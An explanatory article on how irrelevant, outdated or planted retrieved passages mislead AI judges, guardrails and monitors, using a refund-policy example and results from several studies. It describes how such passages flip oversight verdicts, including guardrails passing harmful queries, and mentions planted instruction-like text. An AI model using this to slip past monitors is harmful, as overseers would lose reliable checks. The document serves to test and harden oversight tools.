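# How irrelevant retrieved text misleads AI judges, and how to build oversight tools that withstand it

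## What a retrieval-fed overseer is and what counts as irrelevant text

Many organisations that run AI systems use other AI systems to check them. One language model answers a customer or carries out a task, and a second judges whether the result is acceptable. Any model or person that makes this judgement is an overseer. An overseer often needs facts that are not in the output it reads, such as those in a company policy, the article behind a summary, or the log of what a software agent did last week. Builders commonly supply these facts by retrieval, in which software searches a collection for passages related to a query and adds them to the overseer's input. Some of these passages look relevant but have no bearing on the verdict, and they can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

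### How retrieval works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. In the paper's system, a retriever finds passages, and a generator reads them with the query and writes the answer.

Before any query arrives, software cuts the documents in the collection into passages and indexes them. When a query arrives, the retriever scores passages by their similarity to it. The older method counts shared words. BM25, the standard formula of this type, scores a passage higher the more often the query's words occur in it and the rarer those words are in the collection. *A Survey on Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that counting words often misses meaning. For example, a search for "money back" can miss a clause on refunds.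 The newer method uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. With either method, the retriever keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is the retrieval depth, and a template joins them to the query to form the prompt.

In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) cut English Wikipedia into about 27.9 million passages of at least 1,000 characters each, ranked them against each query with BM25, and attached the top five. They write the query $x$ with its retrieved text as $x_{\text{RAG}} = T(x, R_k(x))$, where $R_k$ is the retriever and $T$ is the template.

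That formula measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether it helps. Because the ranking is relative, a search with k = 5 returns five passages even from a collection that holds nothing useful, unless the builder also sets a minimum score. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), a paper on testing search systems, defines a relevant document as one that would satisfy the need behind the query, and warns its graders that a shared topic is not enough. For example, a document about machine learning for language processing shares a topic with a query about machine learning for medical imaging, but isn't relevant to it.

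### The first evidence

Freda Shi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems, without using a search engine, and found that accuracy fell sharply with the best prompting methods of the time. Accuracy fell less when they sampled several solutions and took the most common answer, or when they told the model to ignore irrelevant information.

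Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found the same weakness with real search results. One of their questions was who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B, a small open model, answered correctly from memory, but answered wrongly when its prompt included a retrieved passage about an actor named Jason who had played a character called Cooper.

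They ran Llama-2-13B on five sets of questions, using a prompt whose worked examples contained both good and poor search results. The top Google result raised the score on Natural Questions, a set of everyday factual queries, from 29.6 to 40.6. It lowered the score on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out which facts it needs, from 65.6 to 59.6, and on a set of estimation problems from 27.7 to 25.6. A random passage lowered the score on all five sets, by 14 points on average. The researchers read 240 of the apparent failures and confirmed that retrieval had caused the error in 73% of them. Llama-2-13B is far behind current models, so the sizes of these losses are of historical interest only. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the same question in models that reason step by step, and other later studies examine it in overseers.

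### Overseers that read retrieved text

Fact-checkers were the first retrieval-fed overseers. They search for evidence about a claim and judge whether the evidence supports it. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists fact-checking among the earliest uses of retrieval beyond question answering.

A judge is a language model that reads an output and reports whether it is acceptable and what is wrong with it. Many judges check an output against its source, the material the output had to respect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant had three retrieved passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When given the passages, the same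 judge flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Removing retrieval is therefore not a general fix for bad retrieval, since a judge may need the retrieved text to catch an error. Kumar and colleagues also observe that standard judge templates have no place for the policy the assistant was meant to follow, so a builder who wants a policy check has to supply the policy another way.

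Guardrails label a user's request or a system's response as safe or unsafe, usually before the request reaches the model or the response reaches the user. She et al. study guardrails that receive the request with the retrieved documents already attached.

Monitors read the record of an AI system's actions and flag misconduct or error. Some look up earlier cases. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), every guard agent first searches a memory of past cases, using a similarity threshold and a cap on the number of matches. Other designs work from a written policy. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) reads a policy and a recorded interaction, then identifies the rules the agent broke.

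### The refund case

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that handles refunds. A customer in Ireland bought headphones on 2 March 2026 and asks for the money back on 22 March. The assistant grants a full refund. A judge must decide whether that reply obeys company policy, and with k = 4 the search returns:

- the current Irish clause, in force since 1 February 2026, which allows refunds within 14 days of purchase;
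- the previous Irish clause, which allowed 30 days;
- the Canadian clause, which allows 30 days;
- a memo about resurfacing the office car park.

Twenty days have passed, so the reply breaks the policy and the judge should flag it. If the judge applies the old Irish clause or the Canadian one, it will wrongly pass the reply. If the assistant had refused the refund, either clause would lead the judge to flag a correct reply.

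Errors in both directions occur in practice. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) examines ten cases in which retrieved papers turned a judge's correct verdict on whether a research idea was new into a wrong one. Some judges dismissed contributions they had earlier considered novel, although nothing in the papers contradicted the novelty. In another case, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad combination of known parts, but called it novel when the papers were in its prompt. The researchers kept only cases where all three repeated calls agreed, both without the papers and with them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the ten cases were hand-picked, they don't show how often the error occurs.

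The car-park memo is a random passage, meaning it has no relation to the query. It contains no rival refund period for the judge to adopt, but it may still lead the judge to a wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues analysed errors on Natural Questions and found that when the model had a low-ranked but related passage, its wrong answer appeared in that passage 77% of the time. With a random passage, this happened 37% of the time, so most of those errors came about in some way other than copying. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant material lowered the scores of two newer answering models on a question set, from 0.316 and 0.446 with no material to 0.200 and 0.204.

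The Canadian clause is topically close to the query but lacks what the judge needs. This makes it a distracting passage, or "hard negative" in the search literature. A passage's distracting effect is how strongly it misleads a model. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the confidence of retrieval-fed models, divides distracting passages into three kinds. Some concern the same entity as the query, such as a specification sheet for the headphones. Others describe the same relation between different parties, as the Canadian clause does. Others share only the broad theme, such as an article on the history of mail-order returns.

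Past cases can mislead in the same way as clauses. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small models that approve or withhold actions such as refunds and file deletions. In the refund task, a refund above the approval limit needs a manager's approval. Each model worked through ten items. The seventh was always forbidden, and the third was either an ordinary item or a look-alike of the seventh whose restriction someone had properly lifted. Releasing the look-alike was correct, but the worst-affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, then released the forbidden item in 813 of 1,536 episodes, compared with 84 when the third item was ordinary. Qwen3.8-27B released it in 17 episodes after a look-alike and in none after an ordinary item. Violations also rose as the look-alike's value, such as its refund amount, got closer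 to the forbidden item's. These precedents came from the model's own session rather than from a search. Still, a monitor that searches old cases by similarity will tend to fetch this type of look-alike, so the result is a reason to test such a monitor before relying on it.

The previous Irish clause is outdated and contradicts the current one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals of advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. With no instruction to trust the outdated document, it overturned 30% of the answers a Llama model had right without it, and 37% of a Qwen model's. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers. A filter that looks for forged or low-quality documents has no basis for removing outdated text, because the text is authentic. Contradictory text can also be invented, and *NOVA*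 has a separate category for passages that match the topic and support a specific wrong answer.

A fifth passage might come from the shop's staff handbook: "Approve all refund requests during the January sale." This is instruction-like text. It was meant for human staff, but the judge might treat it as an order to itself. *AdaGuard* addresses this by putting the trusted policy in the system instruction and the record of the interaction in a separate, marked-off region treated as untrusted. Under its rules, an injected instruction in the record is not in itself a violation; the verdict depends on what the agent then did.

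Planted text differs from the other kinds in its origin. Someone put it in the collection so that a search would return it and it would sway the reader. One example is a false "policy update" on a wiki page that outside sellers can edit. Planted text may look like an outdated clause, a foreign clause or an order.

### Irrelevant to which question?

Which of these labels fits a passage depends on the facts of the case. If the customer lived in Toronto, the Canadian clause would decide the case. If the purchase had been made in January, and the shop applies the terms in force on the day of purchase, the previous Irish clause would decide it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a test around this dependence on dates. They took 48 internet standards that later documents had replaced and wrote answers citing the old document. Each answer appeared once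 with a date after the replacement, which made it wrong, and once with a date before it, which made it right. A judge that objects to every old citation would therefore reject all the right answers along with the wrong ones.

Whether a passage is relevant depends as much on the overseer's question as on the facts of the case. None of the four passages, not even the correct clause, helps a guardrail decide whether the refund reply is *safe*. The experiment by She et al. relies on the same distinction, since a Wikipedia passage can be relevant to a harmful request without making the request harmless. The problem also arises whenever a builder reuses the passages that the assistant retrieved for the customer's question, because the judge has a different question to answer. Anyone who labels passages for a test should therefore label each one against the overseer's question and the date and place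 of the case.

### Counting an overseer's errors

The catch rate is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Balanced accuracy combines them:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{catch rate} + 1 - \text{false-alarm rate}\right)$$

A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance level. When bad replies are rare, plain accuracy overrates an overseer that flags few of them. If 5% of replies are bad, a judge that passes every reply has an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

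Shah and colleagues' counts for one judge, GPT-5.5, illustrate the measures. The bad answers cite a document that has been replaced, while the good ones cite an older document that is still in force because a newer one updates it without replacing it. In two of the three conditions, the judge was also given a line from an amendment record, which lists replaced documents.

| What the judge saw | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
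|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both documents | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 96% | 17% | 0.90 |
| Both documents and a correct record | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Both documents and a record with half its replacements missing | 33 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 69% | 0% | 0.84 |

When the record lacked a replacement, its line listed the old document as still in force. The judge then missed 13 more bad answers than it had with the documents alone, and its catch rate fell from 96% to 69%. That drop matters most to a shop that mainly fears wrongful refunds, but balanced accuracy fell by only about 0.05 because the eight false alarms disappeared at the same time.

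The false-alarm rate also depends on which good answers the tester picks. When given both documents and no record, GPT-5.5 raised one false alarm on the 48 answers that cited the newer document and none on the 48 that cited the old document at a date before its replacement. Its false-alarm rate is 6% over all 144 good answers, but 17% over the 48 that most resemble a fault.

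## Measuring how strongly a passage misleads a model

Catch rates and false-alarm rates measure how often an overseer goes wrong, but they don't identify which passage misled it. Labeling passages "distracting" doesn't separate the mildly confusing ones from the very misleading ones. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave each passage a score between 0 and 1 for how distracting it is. They designed the score for models that answer questions, but a builder can adapt it to a judge.

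### How the score works

The test uses one question and one passage that does not answer it. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, not from its own knowledge, and to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Since the passage never does, NO-RESPONSE is always the right output. The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model does something else:

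$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To score a passage, the researchers put NO-RESPONSE in the prompt where the answer would go, ran the model over the text once, and read the probability it had given to the first token of NO-RESPONSE. The score is 1 minus this probability. The method requires no generated text and little compute, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

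The measurement also requires passages that lack the answer, so the researchers discarded any passage that contained the reference answer and used a separate model to discard passages that implied it.

One of their questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. They had a language model write two irrelevant passages:

- Passage A reports a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and explains why people find it plausible.
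- Passage B is about two other Willie Nelson songs and the films that used them.

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, gave NO-RESPONSE a probability of 0.032 after passage A and 0.977 after passage B, giving scores of 0.968 and 0.023. For the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the scores were 0.043 and 0.000, so it ranked the passages in the same order but would almost always have abstained on both. For Falcon-3-3B, another small model, passage A scored 1.000. When the researchers gave Falcon the correct passage followed by passage A, it wrongly answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When they replaced passage A with passage B, it answered correctly.

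### What the score leaves out

The score counts any answer as distraction, even a correct one. A model that knows the answer may give it from memory despite the instruction. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this would affect all passages for a question similarly, so they use the score only to rank passages for the same question. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because some passages make a model more likely to give a remembered answer. For example, in *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina. Its top completions included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence beforehand about Russian being the main language of Russia, the top completions shifted to "Spanish".

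The score also relies on the model following the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often answered with whatever the passage contained instead, so its high scores partly reflect a failure to follow the instruction.

Finally, the test covers one passage at a time, so it can't show whether two passages that repeat the same wrong answer mislead a model more than one does, or whether the correct passage would have protected the model. The researchers separately tested the effect of adding the correct passage.

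### Results from seven models

Amiraz and colleagues used 4,700 questions from four public sets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They tested seven open models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

The models' scores had high rank correlations, so they ranked passages similarly by how misleading they were. A builder could therefore use a cheap model to find candidate passages. But scores for single passages sometimes differed widely between models. For a question about who started "Roses are red", a passage on who supposedly wrote the poem scored 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B and only 0.05 with the 70-billion-parameter model. The final scoring should therefore use the judge that will be deployed.

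To see whether the score predicts errors, the researchers put an irrelevant passage beside the correct one. They called passages scoring below 0.2 weak and those above 0.8 hard. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly with the correct passage alone, and the points it lost when the researchers added an irrelevant one:

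| Model | Correct passage only | Points lost with a weak passage | Points lost with a hard passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard passages lowered every model's performance more than weak ones did. Because the researchers added the passages themselves, we can conclude that adding them caused the drops. The cut-offs are a little awkward because they compare scores across different questions, while the defence against the memory problem relies on comparing passages only within one question. Still, the result suggests that the score is also informative across questions, at least at its extremes.

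The researchers also had a language model write four kinds of misleading passage. In the refund case, where an Irish customer has 14 days, the equivalents might be:

| Kind | Refund example |
|---|---|
| Related topic | "Customers can exchange headphones at any Irish branch." |
| Hypothetical | "If the shop adopted its Canadian terms in Ireland, customers would have 30 days." |
| Negated | "It is a common mistake that Irish customers have 30 days." |
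| Modal (stated as uncertain) | "Irish customers may have 30 days." |

Of the four kinds of passage, modal passages had the highest average scores and related-topic passages the lowest. A passage that names a wrong answer while hedging or denying it can therefore mislead more than one that names no answer. The comparison between kinds is rough, because the generated passages didn't keep to their categories. Passage A above was written as a modal passage, but it also says outright that the belief is false. The "Roses are red" passage was a negated one, and it denies that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote the lines. Llama-3.1-8B answered with Pierre de Ronsard, whom the passage credits with early verses of this type and doesn't rule out as the author.

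Passages from an ordinary search were more distracting on average than most of the generated ones. But for about 48% of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than the best search pipeline did, so a test set built only from search results will miss some of the most distracting passages.

### Why better search returns more misleading errors

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had higher distracting effects than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. A reranker is a second model that reads the query together with each of the leading passages (here the top 20) and reorders them.

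This is a selection effect, because these averages cover only passages without the answer, and such a passage stays at the top of a good ranking only if it closely resembles an answer. That resemblance also misleads the model that reads it. For example, one question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. The search with reranking returned a passage about episodes from a different dubbing company, which started on the same channel on 29 September 2007. The passage has the right programme and channel and includes a date, and it scored 1.000 with all seven models.

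In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) had already tried to solve the problem with a retriever trained to reject hard negatives, but it didn't help. One distracting passage from their standard retriever lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 56% to 43%, and one from the specially trained retriever lowered it to 41%.

Better search can still help, because it also finds the right passage more often. In the same study, BM25 put a passage with the answer among the top four for 52% of questions, compared with 48% for the neural retriever. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was also 3 to 4 points higher with BM25. In the refund case, a better search would drop the car-park memo and find the current Irish clause more reliably, but the remaining wrong passages would mostly be other refund clauses. The builder should therefore retest the judge after every change to the retriever.

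### Do random passages help?

The best-known finding of Cuconasu and colleagues is that random passages sometimes improved models' answers. They placed the correct passage directly before the question and put other passages ahead of it. Llama-2-7B answered 56.4% of the questions correctly with the correct passage alone. Adding one random passage lowered this to 48.6%, but adding fourteen raised it to 58.6%. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon did not improve in this test.

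They also added random passages to ordinary search results. With four retrieved passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose by up to 0.07, from a base of 0.19. The paper's abstract reports this as a 35% improvement, which is a relative gain, not 35 percentage points. Even nonsense made of random words helped. The researchers suggested that extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating too narrowly, but they called a full theory of the effect an open problem.

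Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and got the same results. Then they looked at the set-up. The original prompt demanded an answer of at most five tokens, and the software cut off every output after fifteen. It also gave chat models plain text without the formatting that they had learned to expect in training. The new study corrected these points and removed the instruction to output "NO-RES" when no document held the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after these changes:

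| Model | Original set-up, correct passage only | Original set-up, plus 14 random | Revised set-up, correct passage only | Revised set-up, plus 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3 explains much of the apparent benefit of random text. In the original set-up, it seemed to read better with random passages, gaining 53 points, because they made a malfunction rarer. Most of its outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by a fragment of the instructions. In the revised set-up, random passages lowered the scores of all five models by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. Qwen 2.5 still gained about 2 points when the instruction was worded differently, but there is no good reason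 to pad a judge's input with random text.

Mazuryk and colleagues did not rerun the distracting-passage experiment in their revised set-up. The original set-up may therefore have exaggerated the harm from distracting passages too, so the losses measured by Amiraz and colleagues are the better guide.

Newer models lose less accuracy when irrelevant documents are added. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. It added two or four other documents to the input, either on the same subject as the correct one or picked at random from the sets built for other questions. The two groups were similar in length, so a difference in accuracy between them should mostly come from the subject. GPT-5-mini answered 76.3% of questions correctly with the correct document alone, 74.8% with four random documents added, and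 70.7% with four on the same subject. For Grok 4.3 the figures were 74.4%, 70.7% and 68.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost at most about 2 percentage points in any condition.

The researchers ran each condition once, and when they added four documents, the same-subject ones were slightly longer. The gap between the two kinds of document was statistically significant for GPT-5-mini when they pooled both amounts, but they describe the general pattern as only directional. Their result still supports the view that documents on the same subject do harm beyond the length they add.

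### Why irrelevant text changes the answer

Part of the explanation is that language models favour tokens that have already appeared in their input. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. They put a short context before a simple factual query and measured how it changed the model's logit for a token $t$, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

$$\Delta_t = \text{logit}(t \mid \text{context}) - \text{logit}(t \mid \text{no context})$$

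For example, when a model was told that bananas are white inside and then asked for the colour of the inside of a mango, "white" became a more likely answer. Words from the context also became more likely when the context was about another subject, or was just a single random word such as "Promotion". All five models tested showed the effect, and the probability of a token that had appeared in the context could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Only the context changed between runs, so the context caused these increases.

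The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible for the effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 1,024 of these components, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each type of fact, the researchers found a small set of heads, between 3% and 11% of the total, whose removal suppressed the effect. For questions about capital cities, the set had 36 heads. Without any context, the misleading city ranked on average 1,757th among the model's possible next tokens. With the context, it rose to 38th, and when the researchers switched off the 36 heads, it fell back to 1,290th. This is also causal evidence, since they intervened on the heads directly. Switching off the heads only slightly reduced the model's ability on other tasks.

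Entrainment made the wrong answer more likely but usually didn't make it the top answer, since the correct capital still ranked first on average in all these conditions. Each type of fact had its own set of heads, so a builder couldn't remove the effect for all facts by turning off one set. Copying also doesn't explain every error, as the results of Yoran and colleagues with random passages showed.

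Entrainment also changes with model size. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from one family, ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 logits in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A second family showed the same pattern. These models are all small by current standards and the trend may not continue, but it is a reason to test a judge on plausible false clauses as well as random text.

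In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) introduced NoisyBench, a benchmark that adds distractors to eleven existing tests. They also measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one, by giving Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems containing irrelevant statistics. The model's attention to the irrelevant tokens was much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The attention may have caused the errors, but this is a correlation, and a problem that is confusing for other reasons could produce both.

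They also found that as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the model's reasoning got longer. This is also a correlation, because the groups they compared contained different mixtures of random documents, old chats and purpose-written hard negatives. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning. In another test, they increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten, and the model's uncertainty about its next tokens rose steadily. Because they controlled the number directly, they could tell that the added distractors caused the rise.

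### The cost of length alone

Every retrieved passage also lengthens the input. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of distraction by inserting filler between the evidence and the question in each problem. The filler was essays in one version and blank spaces in another. In a third, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left only the greater distance between evidence and question.

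Even with masking, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B fell across four tasks in mathematics, knowledge and programming, by 2 to 11 points with 3,750 masked tokens and by 8 to 50 points with 30,000. Llama could still retrieve the evidence, since in a separate test with 30,000 tokens of filler it recited the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases. To rule out distance as the explanation, the researchers put the blank spaces before the evidence, so that the question followed it directly. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. Because the researchers changed only the filler, these results show that it caused the drop in both models.

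The evidence is more mixed for the commercial models tested, which are now old. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on adding up variables. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the mathematics. A Claude model fell to the level of guessing on a multiple-choice test, but lost about 5 or 6 points on the other tasks.

Chroma, a company that makes search databases, called the general decline "context rot" in a 2025 report by Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber. Lee and colleagues cite that report on the harm of adding information indiscriminately, and argue that research on long inputs has given too little attention to the quality of the text.

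Length is a minor concern for the refund judge, which reads four short passages, but it matters more for a monitor that reads a week of logs. Du and colleagues found that it can help to have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt containing only that copy. On school mathematics problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model copies the right evidence, and a judge that mistakes the Canadian clause for the relevant one would copy that clause instead.

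### Adapting the score to a judge

For a judge, the choice between answering and abstaining becomes a choice between giving a verdict and reporting insufficient evidence. The prompt contains the case $c$ (the customer's country, the dates and the assistant's reply) and one passage $p$. It tells the judge to decide from that passage alone whether the reply obeys the refund policy, and to output PASS, FLAG or INSUFFICIENT. The score is then:

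$$DE_c(p) = 1 - P(\text{INSUFFICIENT} \mid c, p)$$

The three labels should begin with different tokens, so that one run gives the probability of each. Suppose a judge produced the following invented numbers for the refund that breaks the 14-day rule, where the right verdict is FLAG:

| Passage | PASS | FLAG | INSUFFICIENT | Distracting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
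| Car-park memo | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Canadian refund clause (30 days) | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Irish exchange clause (14 days) | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The Canadian clause and the exchange clause have the same score, but only the Canadian clause leads to the wrong verdict here. The exchange clause leads to the right verdict for a bad reason, and relying on it would fail if the shop later allowed more time for exchanges than for refunds. The probability of the wrong verdict is therefore worth recording alongside the distracting effect.

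The row without a passage is a control. If the judge gives a verdict there, it is relying on something other than retrieved text, such as an assumption about normal refund periods or a flaw in the reply. Cases where the reply alone settles the verdict don't belong in this test, because INSUFFICIENT would be the wrong output for them.

A further control uses the current Irish clause, which settles the case, to check that the judge gives the right verdict when it has the information it needs. The builder needs this control because a judge that always outputs INSUFFICIENT would get a perfect 0 on every misleading passage and be useless.

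An outdated clause, such as the previous Irish one, is a fair test only if the passage or the case includes the date on which the clause was replaced. Without that date, the judge cannot determine that the clause no longer applies, and a high score reflects missing information more than a weakness in the judge.

Many current judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probability of the first token isn't useful. The builder can instead run the same prompt many times and count how often the judge gives a verdict. With 50 runs, the standard error of the resulting score is at most about 0.07, which is small enough to separate the Canadian clause from the memo but not to rank two similar clauses. This method also works with services that don't return token probabilities.

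It is also possible to measure the pull on the verdict directly. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures distraction as the change that a context makes to the log-probability of some other response. Applied to a judge with the correct verdict $v$, this would be:

$$\log P(v \mid c, p) - \log P(v \mid c)$$

A negative value means the passage made the correct verdict less likely. Unlike the distracting effect, this version needs no instruction to abstain, so it also works when the case already includes the correct clause.

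Amiraz and colleagues argue that their score should carry over to other tasks, but they tested it only on question answering. A builder should therefore use it to find the most misleading passages in a collection, then put those passages beside the correct clause to see whether the judge's verdict changes.

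## Testing whether retrieved text changes an overseer's verdicts

The most direct way to test an overseer is to give it the same case with and without retrieved text and compare the verdicts. Studies that did this seem to disagree about how much irrelevant text matters. She and colleagues found that it changed about one guardrail verdict in ten, while a later study found almost no change in judges' overall scores. The studies used different measures, which explains some of the disagreement and affects how a builder should design a test.

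### The paired test

A flip is a case in which the two verdicts differ. If $v_i$ is the verdict on case $i$ without the retrieved text and $v'_i$ is the verdict with it, the flip rate over $N$ cases is:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of cases with } v_i \neq v'_i}{N}$$

Calculating the flip rate doesn't require labeled cases, because it only compares the overseer's own verdicts with each other. The online shop could run the test on a month of logged refund replies without deciding which of them broke the policy. But the flip rate doesn't measure accuracy. It is zero for a judge that passes every reply and high for one that corrects its mistakes after reading the right clause.

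To separate harm from benefit, the builder does need labels. A negative flip turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, and a positive flip does the opposite. When all the cases are bad, each negative flip is a newly missed case and each positive flip is a newly caught one. If $f$ is the flip rate and $n$ is the share of flips that are negative, the share of bad cases missed rises by:

$$fn - f(1-n) = f(2n-1)$$

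The right baseline depends on what text the overseer needs. A guardrail that checks whether a request is harmful usually needs no documents, so its baseline can be the request alone. The refund judge needs the current Irish clause, so its baseline should be the case plus that clause, and the second condition should add the passages under test. If the baseline left out all retrieved text, the comparison would mix the benefit of the clause with the harm from the other passages.

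### Five guardrails and five Wikipedia passages

One study tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which are Llama models fine-tuned to classify unsafe content, and two general models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, given a guardrail prompt. The researchers attached the top five Wikipedia passages, all benign, to each of 6,795 harmful queries from seven public sets. The right verdict was therefore always "unsafe".

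They also tested the guardrails on 54,179 responses, which eight language models wrote with the passages in their prompts. Each guardrail judged the same response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. These responses had no labels, so the researchers read 150 of the cases where the verdict changed, 30 for each guardrail.

| | Verdicts on queries | Verdicts on responses |
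|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Average share of flips that were negative | 72% | 64% |

The differences between guardrails matter more than the averages. On queries, Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, and both GPT-oss models flipped less often than the Llama Guards. On responses, Llama Guard 4 had the lowest flip rate of the three Llama Guards, while GPT-oss-20B went from the second-lowest rate overall to the highest. A builder therefore can't assume that a guardrail will be stable on responses because it is stable on queries. The share of response flips that were negative, meaning that a correct verdict became wrong, ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. These figures are rough because only 30 flips were sampled per guardrail, but most of the sampled flips for Llama Guard 3 were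 corrections.

To test whether relevance mattered, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with five random ones. On queries, random passages caused fewer flips than retrieved ones for Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. On responses, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. Passages on the query's topic are therefore somewhat more disruptive for most guardrails, but random ones still cause many flips. Replacing BM25 with a neural retriever also lowered most flip rates but came nowhere near eliminating flips.

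The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless queries from two sets that measure whether models refuse too much. Adding the passages flipped about 14% of verdicts on these queries, but only 33% of the flips were negative, so the passages removed more false alarms than they added. Harmless encyclopaedia text seems to make guardrails more likely to answer "safe", which improves accuracy on safe queries but reduces it on unsafe ones. A test that used only safe queries would therefore give the false impression that retrieval improves the guardrail. The researchers suggest that guardrails may associate informational text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complex, but they did not test these explanations.

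### From flip rates to missed cases

Llama Guard 4 flipped its verdict on 24% of harmful queries, and 90% of those flips were from unsafe to safe. Out of 1,000 harmful queries, 240 verdicts would flip. The guardrail would miss 216 queries it had caught before and catch 24 it had missed, so it would catch 192 fewer overall, a drop of 19.2 percentage points.

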